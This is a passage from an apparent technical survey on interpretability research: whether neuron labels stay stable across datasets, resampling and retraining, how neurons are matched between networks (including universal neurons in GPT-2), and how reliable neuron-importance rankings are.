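Some meaning did carry over between datasets. The team sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it across all four datasets, but almost none would do so by chance. The words that most often showed the trend were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was". The stable part of a neuron's behaviour may therefore be less striking than the pattern in its top ten sentences.

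*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly answers the BERT study. It examines neurons that promote one particular next token, and suggests that they behave more consistently across contexts than the neurons in that study. Its examples also come from the Pile, a large mixture of datasets, and each set of top examples included text from at least two of those datasets. The authors acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

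Neurons in image models can also get different labels when the test images change. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with the image collection ADE20k and once with Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons.

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
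|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | tv (0.086) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

The disagreements in the first two rows are harmless because the labels are close in meaning, but those in the last three are not. When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the label from one collection on the other, its score was usually below the method's cutoff of 0.04. This is evidence against the explanation that the neurons are polysemantic and respond to, say, both pool tables and horses. The researchers suspect that the disagreements come from differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. They recommend labelling with images similar to those the network was trained on.

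### What the GPT-4 explanations missed

A label can also be unstable because it covers only part of what a neuron does. Two labels for the same neuron could then differ but be equally accurate, because each describes a different part.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how much of a neuron's activity the labels from OpenAI's 2023 project could miss. The paper tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, it used some sentences with words that fit the explanation and others with words on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and the explanations fit only 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

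These neurons had high scores because OpenAI tested each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake would show up only if a random excerpt contained "2001", which is very unlikely, so the explanation would probably get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure of accuracy.

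The paper also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For example, if a set of neurons carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The paper used such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects, but the paper found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

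These results are about one early method. Descriptions that AI agents wrote in 2026 appear more accurate, although researchers scored them on different tests.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues treat labelling noise as a statistical question, starting from an analogy with machine learning. In machine learning, researchers search for a network that matches a fixed concept, such as "cat". In labelling, they search for a concept that matches a fixed neuron, and the labelling data, which Yan and colleagues call the probing dataset, corresponds to the training data.

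Labelling can therefore overfit, just as training can. With enough candidate concepts, one may match the neuron by chance on the images used to label it and fail on new ones. This is the best-of-many problem again, with many concepts instead of many neurons.

Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ be the true agreement between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ over all images of the relevant kind, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c)$ the agreement measured on the dataset. The paper proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

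$$\max_{c \in C}\ \bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\bigr| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

where $r(\delta)$ is the margin of error for a single concept at confidence $1-\delta$. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts is a Bonferroni correction. It follows that the concept with the best measured score has a true score at most $2r$ below that of the truly best concept. When the score is accuracy and the dataset has $n$ independent images, the margin is

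$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Other scores follow the same formula, but only some of the images count towards $n$. Precision is the share of images with the neuron on that contain the concept, so $n$ is the number of images with the neuron on. Recall is the share of images with the concept that turn the neuron on, so $n$ is the number of images with the concept. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it.

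The table applies the formulas to two cases from the paper's simulations, using 10,000 images, 1,000 candidate concepts and 95% confidence. In both cases, the neuron is on for about 5% of the images. The concept is present in 5% of the images in one case and 0.1% in the other.

| Score | Images that count | Margin, common concept | Margin, rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 0.02 | 0.02 |
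| IoU | Neuron on or concept present | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Precision | Neuron on | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recall | Concept present | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | $n$ × share with concept × share without | 0.11 | 0.73 |

A margin of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a score almost uninformative. The margin is this wide because only about ten images contain the rare concept. In the simulations, as the theory predicted, recall and AUROC were by far the least reliable scores for the rare concept. In another simulation, with 1,000 candidate concepts, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of images, so halving the error takes about four times as many images.

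Accuracy is a poor choice despite its small margin. The common concept matches the neuron on 96% of images, but a concept that never appears would match it on 95%, because the neuron is usually off. The 0.01 difference is less than twice the margin, so 10,000 images can't guarantee that the right concept scores higher. The two concepts have IoU scores of 0.43 and 0, a difference well above twice the IoU margin.

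### How often the label changes

Yan and colleagues measure stability directly with the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. They create 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by sampling its images with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They then label the neuron using each dataset and count how often each label is chosen. Because the network has to process each image only once, 100 rounds added only about 30% to the running time in one test.

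The counts also give a set of candidate labels. The procedure adds labels, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for, say, 95 of the 100 rounds. Any label outside the set won at most five rounds. If the right concept has a better than even chance of winning each round, it will almost never win so few, so it is very probably in the set. The paper uses this reasoning to derive a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right concept.

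The guarantee assumes that the list contains one right concept, and that its true score beats every other concept's by some gap $\Delta$. When the score is accuracy, the formula above limits the chance of a wrong label in one round to $2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, that limit is under 1% for a gap of 0.05, but above 100% for a gap of 0.02, so it guarantees nothing there. The scores of near-synonyms will often differ by less than 0.02. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, expresses doubt that many real neurons have a single correct description, because some are polysemantic and others respond to visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

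The proof also assumes the rounds are independent, but bootstrap samples all come from the same images. If those images are misleading, most rounds will be wrong. The sets are useful for describing how much the label varies, but the stated probability is most reliable when each round uses fresh data.

The team tested two labelling methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, on three image networks. CLIP-Dissect needs no hand-marked images because it uses a model trained on images and captions to estimate which concepts an image contains. The last column below is calculated from the first column of results and gives the range that must contain the average chance that two rounds agree on a neuron's label.

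| Method | Network | Average share of rounds won by the top label | Average number of labels needed to cover 90% of rounds | Two rounds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 45–67% |
| CLIP-Dissect | ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 26–51% |
| CLIP-Dissect | ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 29–54% |
| Network Dissection | ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 63–79% |
| Network Dissection | ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 83–91% |
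| Network Dissection | ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 8–28% |

Stability depends on the method as well as the network. Network Dissection was the more stable of the two methods on ViT-B/16 but the less stable on ConvNeXt-Base. High stability doesn't make a label correct, since a method that labeled every neuron "texture" would score 100% for stability.

A neuron's label can also change with the size of the dataset. CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on how many images were used, from 100 to 50,000. These labels are related, so a comparison that accepted only identical words would exaggerate the change.

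The last column is the baseline for a study of retraining. If someone retrained ConvNeXt-Base, labelled both versions with Network Dissection and found that 80% of the labels had changed, this would be no evidence that the neurons had changed, because labels for the same neuron differ at least 72% of the time. An 80% change in ViT-B/16 with the same method would be strong evidence, because at most 17% of its repeated labels differ. The 72% and 17% figures assume that both labels come from resamples of one image collection. If the researcher also switched collections, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, many more labels could change even without retraining.

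## Matching neurons between networks trained from different seeds

To find out whether a neuron's label survives retraining, a researcher first has to decide which neuron in the new network to check. A role is equally likely to end up at any index, so the researcher looks for the neuron that behaves most like the old one, a step known as matching. Most studies of retraining test only whether a close counterpart exists and don't compare labels.

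Researchers usually match neurons by their activations. They run both networks on the same inputs and compute the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change its correlations. Weights are harder to compare because two transformers trained from different seeds use different coordinates for the residual stream.

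### Ways of pairing the neurons

Suppose that layers A and B have three neurons each, with these invented correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simplest method, best match, pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B that correlates with it most. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, A3 is paired with B3, and B2 is left over, with an average correlation of 0.77. If we start from B instead, B1 and B2 are both paired with A1 and the average is 0.73, so the score depends on which network we start from. A stricter version keeps only pairs that are each other's best match, here A1–B1 and A3–B3. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses this version.

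One-to-one assignment gives every neuron a different partner and makes the total correlation as high as possible. The best of the six possible assignments here is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with an average correlation of 0.70. This assignment excludes A1–B1, the highest correlation in the table, because that pair would leave A2 with a correlation of at most 0.2. A researcher checking whether A1's label survived would therefore look at B1 under best match and at B2 under one-to-one assignment.

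A large layer has too many possible assignments to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. It relies on the fact that subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column changes the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, and so doesn't change which assignment is best.

1. Replace each correlation by its shortfall from the highest value in its row. The rows become (0, 0.2, 0.8), (0, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3, 0). The zeros are the best matches, and two of them compete for B1.
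2. Subtract the smallest value in each column from that column. Only B2's column changes, from (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) to (0, 0.4, 0.1).
3. Look for a complete assignment that uses only zeros. There is now one, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, and no other assignment can beat it. In harder cases the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until such an assignment appears.

Other methods allow for the possibility that several neurons share a role. One-to-many matching predicts each neuron in B from a weighted sum of neurons in A, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero:

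$$\min_{w}\ \Bigl\lVert y_j - \sum_i w_i x_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $y_j$ lists the activations of neuron $j$ in B over all the inputs, $x_i$ lists those of neuron $i$ in A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a LASSO model. The neurons in A with nonzero weights jointly correspond to neuron $j$. Many-to-many matching instead pools the neurons of both networks and sorts them into groups, with strong correlations within groups and weak ones between them.

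Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*, extends one-to-one assignment to layers of different sizes. If the layers have $N_A$ and $N_B$ neurons and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,r_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_A}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_B}$$

A plan distributes a weight of $1/N_A$ from each neuron in A across the neurons in B, so that each neuron in B receives a total of exactly $1/N_B$. When the layers are the same size, the best score can be achieved without splitting any neuron's weight, so it equals the average correlation of the best one-to-one assignment.

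The paper shows with a small example how best match can mislead. Networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common. A third network, Z, has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in X and Y. Best match gives X and Z a perfect score, and Y and Z as well, so one might conclude that X and Y are alike. In soft matching, each neuron of X has a share of 1/3, but its copy in Z has a share of only 1/6. The rest has to be matched to unrelated neurons, so the score for X and Z is $3 \times 1/6 = 0.5$.

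The right method depends on the claim. Best match is enough to show whether some neuron in the new network has a given role, even if two old neurons share a counterpart. But it overstates how similar two whole layers are, especially when one of them is very wide.

### Early comparisons of image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers, all close copies of AlexNet, from different seeds. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The team computed correlations over the whole ImageNet validation set and reported results mainly for one pair of networks. The table covers the five convolutional layers. Its last column gives the average error when the team predicted one network's units from a weighted sum of the other's, fitted without a penalty.

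| Layer | Units | No match with a correlation above 0.5 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Best match and one-to-one assignment gave most units the same partner, particularly the well-matched ones. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because networks have different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit.

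Li and colleagues' other results support this explanation for the early layers. With a penalty that favored using few units, they could predict a first-layer unit from an average of 4.7 units in the other network, and a second-layer unit from 2.5, without losing much accuracy. When they grouped units from both networks, they found four second-layer units in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. They conclude that the networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that either one unit or a small group may represent a feature.

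The prediction errors for layers 3 to 5 are harder to interpret. Without a penalty, they were 0.43 to 0.48, which is poor, since every layer's error was about 0.5 under the strongest penalty, which severely restricted the model. However, a mild penalty reduced the third layer's error from 0.434 to 0.383, even though the model without a penalty could have used the same weights. Some of the error must therefore have come from the fitting, and the two networks may have had more in common than these figures suggest.

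Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, used a stricter definition that covers both single neurons and groups. A set of neurons $X$ in one network matches a set $Y$ in the other if weighted sums of the neurons in $Y$ can reproduce the activation vector of every neuron in $X$ to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of that vector's length, and vice versa. To find the largest match in a layer, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both networks' layers, removes any that the remaining neurons in the other network can't reproduce, and repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain.

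The team trained five networks from different seeds for each of several VGG and ResNet image classifier designs, and averaged the similarity score over all pairs. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and the output were more alike, but even there the team found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups. The scores varied little between pairs.

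These results appear to show much less matching than Li and colleagues found, but the two studies set very different standards. For a single pair of neurons, the definition requires a cosine similarity of at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ between their activations. Even a loose tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.5$ requires a cosine of at least 0.87. (Cosine and correlation are the same only for activations that average zero, so the comparison with correlations is rough.) Removals can also cascade, because when the algorithm removes one neuron, it may also have to remove any neuron in the other network that needed it for a match.

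Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks really learned different things or whether their measure was poor. When Godfrey and colleagues joined parts of two classifiers, the combined networks lost fairly little accuracy. That would be surprising if the layers had almost nothing in common, so the measure probably misses similarities that matter to the rest of the network.

### Shared axes and shared subspaces

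Two networks can contain the same information without having similar neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls two networks weakly aligned if a linear transformation plus a constant shift turns a layer's activations in one into a layer's activations in the other. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one is a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other. Labels for single neurons can carry over under strong alignment, but weak alignment guarantees only that some *direction* in the second network fits a label from the first.

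Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the axes to test whether networks share more than subspaces. The soft-matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers of ResNet20 classifiers trained from different seeds. If the networks shared a subspace but had unrelated axes, the score should have stayed about the same. The score also fell steadily when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, where the layers differ in size and neurons can't be matched one-to-one.

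*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to brains. It reports that axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images.

Language models seem to share their axes less than vision networks do. De Varda and colleagues found that the residual stream's original coordinates matched between language models only slightly better than rotated ones. A rotation optimised to align two models' axes did much better. In vision networks, they note, the original axes are much closer to the best that any rotation can achieve. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median best-match correlation of only 0.14 for residual coordinates in different language models.

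Those are coordinates of the stream, but MLP neurons have a nonlinearity that makes their axes special. According to de Varda and colleagues, a 2026 theory by Yamins and Nayebi predicts that networks trained on the same hard tasks will converge, down to single units, if the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The idea is that harder tasks have fewer good solutions. Measuring how far MLP neurons in language models converge requires retraining the models and matching the neurons directly.

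De Varda and colleagues also point out that an axis can recur across networks without having a meaning that people can name. Matching tests only for recurrence, so a neuron could have a close counterpart in every retrained network and still have no good label.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues matched individual MLP neurons across five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, and did the same for five GPT-2 Medium models. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile and correlated the activations of every neuron in model *a* with those of every neuron, in any layer, of models *b* to *e*. GPT-2 Medium required about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of models.

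Storing the activations would have taken far too much space, so the team processed the text in a stream and kept only running totals. For activations $x$ and $y$ on $n$ tokens, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum xy - n\bar{x}\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\sum x^2 - n\bar{x}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum y^2 - n\bar{y}^2}}$$

Each sum can grow token by token, so the team could discard the activations as it went.

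The highest of 98,304 correlations will usually be well above zero even if the two models have no matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, which is approximately a random rotation, and found the best match among the resulting mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Bigl(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}\Bigr)$$

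where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. If the models shared only subspaces, a neuron would match the mixtures about as well as the real neurons, and its excess correlation would be close to zero.

The team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. A neuron with an average best match of 0.75 and a baseline of 0.20 has an excess of 0.55, so it passes. The standard is higher for neurons that the mixtures match well. A neuron with a baseline of 0.40 passes only if its best matches average more than 0.90, which is close to the maximum correlation of 1.

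| Model | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

The paper reports 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which is 1.27% of 98,304, but it also gives their share as 1.23%, which would be about 1,209 neurons. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. GPT-2 Small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium, despite having fewer than half as many neurons in total.

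The choice of seed made little difference. For each neuron in GPT-2 Medium, the team found the best correlation in each of the other four models, then subtracted the lowest of these from the highest. The average gap was 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. So if a neuron has a close counterpart in one retrained model, it probably has one in the others. Wang and colleagues' scores for whole layers were similarly steady, which suggests that comparing two or three seeds may be enough to estimate how much two training runs share.

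The low shares also fit Zhu and colleagues' second test, which found no sign that unrelated Llama-type models have many neurons in common.

### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons tend to be off most of the time. Before the nonlinearity, their values are usually negative and occasionally very positive, so the distribution has a strong skew and a high kurtosis. Most other neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights and a strongly negative input bias, which keeps them off unless a specific input turns them on. One would expect this pattern from a neuron that detects a single thing.

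The measure itself may exaggerate the pattern. A random mixture can more easily track a neuron whose activity overlaps with that of many others. This gives the neuron a higher baseline than one that fires rarely and on its own, and makes the threshold harder for it to pass.

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons and used their several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families.

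| Family | What makes the neuron fire | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | The most common family, mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one | One fires after a token containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Mostly in the first three layers |
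| Syntax | A grammatical feature | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or kind of text | Places in Canada, Japan or Latin America; medical text |

Many of these labels describe the token itself or nearby text, perhaps partly because such properties are easy to test automatically. The authors say their tests for topics and contexts miss many interpretable neurons.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons also have a recognisable effect on the output. Some raise the logits of a related set of tokens, and others lower them. "Partition" neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. One of these raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of all others.

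The team also looked for recurring roles by examining weights. In GPT-2 Medium, the output weights of neuron L22.2882 point in nearly the opposite direction to those of the entropy neuron L23.945 (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising L22.2882's activation makes the model's predictions more concentrated. The team found an even clearer pair in GPT-2 Small. Finding pairs in both models supports the claim that separately trained models tend to contain an entropy neuron, although the team documented such a pair in only one seed of each size.

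Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, the team observed 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. The number of distinct labels that carry over must therefore be smaller than 1,253, the number of universal neurons. Duplicates also make it unclear which neurons correspond across models. If five neurons in each model fire on "on", best match may pair all five in one model with the same neuron in the other, and one-to-one assignment may pair them based on tiny differences.

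But few of the duplicates have nearly the same weights. Gurnee and colleagues think the duplicates may agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones, or that each may make somewhat independent errors, so the model gets a better estimate by combining them. If the first explanation is right, a label that covers only the common inputs would carry over to the new network more easily than one that also covers the rare inputs.

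### What the 1–5% figure leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 and say that no principled threshold exists. If two on-or-off neurons each fire on 1% of tokens and their correlation is 0.75, each fires on about 75% of the tokens where the other does. They could easily deserve the same short label, but they could also differ in ways that a more precise label would have to mention. A neuron with an excess of 0.45 doesn't count as universal, even though its counterpart may deserve the same label.

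A direct test would be to label both neurons in each matched pair and check how often the labels agree. That rate would need to be compared with the rate for relabelling a single unchanged neuron, because those labels often disagree too. Correlations don't measure label agreement, so the 1–5% is not an estimate of how many labels stay the same after retraining.

Correlated activations don't guarantee similar effects either. GPT-2 Medium has neurons that raise the probability of years and others that lower it, and both kinds may fire where a year is likely to come next. Matching by activations could therefore pair a neuron that promotes years with one that suppresses them. It could also fail to match two neurons that suppress the same tokens but fire in different places. One could instead match neurons by $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, their effect on each token's logit. This allows comparisons between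 models with the same vocabulary, even if their residual streams use different coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues used these effects to count types of neuron in each of the five models, but they used only activations to calculate the share of neurons that were universal.

A role may also be split over several neurons. Suppose a neuron in the first network fires on every mention of a rare concept, while in the second network $k$ neurons each cover an equal part of the mentions. The best correlation with any one of them is about

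$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 with two neurons and 0.50 with four. A correlation of 0.50 is too low to pass the threshold whatever the baseline, even though the sum of the four neurons would match the original perfectly. The same formula applies when a single neuron in the second network covers the whole concept but also fires on $k-1$ other, equally common concepts, in which case the original label would be incomplete rather than wrong.

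*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) raises a problem for soft matching that comes from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Two networks could learn the same features but distribute them differently across their neurons, and comparing single neurons would then make the networks look less alike than they are. Li and colleagues' predictions from small groups of units were an early way to avoid this problem. The low shares in GPT-2 are good evidence that few neurons have a close individual counterpart, but much weaker evidence that the models learned different things.

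The effect of model size on the share of universal neurons is also unclear. GPT-2 Medium has a lower share than GPT-2 Small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number may decline as models grow. But Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, and its share is less than a third as large, so something other than size must account for that difference. The two models differ in their training data, in how they represent token positions, and in dropout, which only GPT-2 used.

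There seems to be no published replication of the excess-correlation test on larger language models retrained from new seeds, and training several large models just to compare them is expensive. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also examines five GPT-2 models and reports that removing their universal neurons significantly increased the loss. This shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't show that universality is the reason, since universal neurons also tend to have larger weights. The 2026 study that keeps only mutual best matches does address scale, but it uses a different criterion from the excess-correlation test.

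Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, retrained a much larger, 1.7-billion-parameter language model using different seeds, data orders and subsets of the data. They compared the models' predictions rather than their neurons. The predictions differed between models but became more similar as training went on.

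## Whether rankings of important neurons survive

Researchers can't study every neuron in a large model, so they usually rank the neurons and study the top ones first. Gurnee and colleagues picked out neuron L23.945 this way, for its unusually large weights. Retraining a network produces a new ranking, but even a single network has several rankings, because "important" can mean different things.

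### Ways of ranking neurons

Some methods rank neurons by how much information they carry about a property, such as whether a word is a verb. A researcher can measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the property, or the difference in its average activation when the property is present and when it is absent. A researcher can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from all the activations in a layer. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights in such a probe.

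For image classifiers, a common measure is class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. For ReLU neurons, the score is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the neuron fires for only one class.

Other methods try to measure how much the network depends on a neuron. The most direct measures the ablation effect, which is how much worse the network performs when the neuron is set to zero. A less direct method finds the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in other trained networks, on the assumption that separate networks will all learn what is most useful.

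Rescaling can reorder a ranking by weight norms. It can also reorder a ranking by probe weights, unless the researcher standardises the activations before fitting the probe. Rescaling doesn't affect selectivity.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Spearman correlation compares complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ neurons without ties,

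$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In this invented example, the neurons in two networks fill the same five roles but at different indices.

| Role | Index in A | Rank in A | Index in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Plurals | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
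| Brackets | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Commas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The roles have the same order of importance in both networks, except that the two least important are swapped. The Spearman correlation between the networks' importance rankings is 0.9 when neurons are matched by role, but −0.1 when they are matched by index.

Top-$k$ overlap is the number of neurons in the top $k$ of both rankings. If both top-$k$ lists were chosen at random from $N$ neurons, each neuron on one list would have a $k/N$ chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap would be $k^2/N$. Two random top-50 lists from 10,000 neurons share 0.25 neurons on average. They share at least one neuron about 22% of the time and three or more about 0.2% of the time.

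Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-50 lists that share 10 neurons have a Jaccard index of 10/90, or 0.11. To compare results from layers of different sizes, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) divides the index by its chance level. Reporting the overlap itself also helps, because sharing 5 neurons out of 50 is 20 times the chance level in a layer of 10,000 neurons, even though 90% of the list has changed.

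### Why near-duplicates make a ranking fragile

Suppose neurons A and B both fire on years. Their true correlations with the concept are 0.801 and 0.800, and their correlation with each other is 0.98. If a researcher measures these correlations on 1,000 independent inputs and the activations are roughly normal, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.004. That is about four times the true difference, so B will score higher than A in about 40% of samples.

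Ranking neurons by the effect of ablating each one can place redundant neurons far too low, which is usually a worse error than swapping two neighbours in the ranking. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 on years and 0 elsewhere, and a later neuron fires when their sum is above 0.5. Ablating A or B alone doesn't change when the later neuron fires, so both rank at the bottom, but ablating both stops it from firing. If a retrained network has only one neuron that detects years, that neuron could rank near the top, even though detecting years matters just as much in both networks.

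Probe weights depend on the penalty used to train the probe. Suppose a probe works best with a total weight of 2 on neurons A and B, which carry almost the same information, and a weight of 1.5 on an unrelated neuron C. A LASSO penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it is the same however the 2 is split between A and B. Tiny differences in the data may then put all of it on one of them, so that one ranks first and the other last. A ridge penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is lowest when A and B get a weight of 1 each, and C then ranks first. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties so that the probe would pick out individual neurons without keeping only one from each correlated group.

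*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that the problem is unavoidable for rankings of a model's input features. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model faithfully, stay the same across retrained models and put every pair in order. In one test with 50 models trained from different seeds, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable, and the order of the least stable pair was close to random. Averaging scores across many models made rankings much more stable on artificial data. Input features keep their identity when a model is retrained, but researchers would have to match neurons across models before averaging their scores.

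### Rankings that come from probes

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested three ranking methods on M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of the model's word vectors. The Linear method ranks neurons using probe weights. The Gaussian method adds neurons one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. Probeless compares average activations, for example between singular and plural words. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

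The three methods' top-100 lists did overlap. In all 156 cases they shared more neurons than the 1.69 that three random lists would share on average. With Probeless, the lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, compared with an average of 13 for two random lists. The Gaussian lists rarely agreed across languages.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. In about half the cases, one of the two probes did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising individual words.

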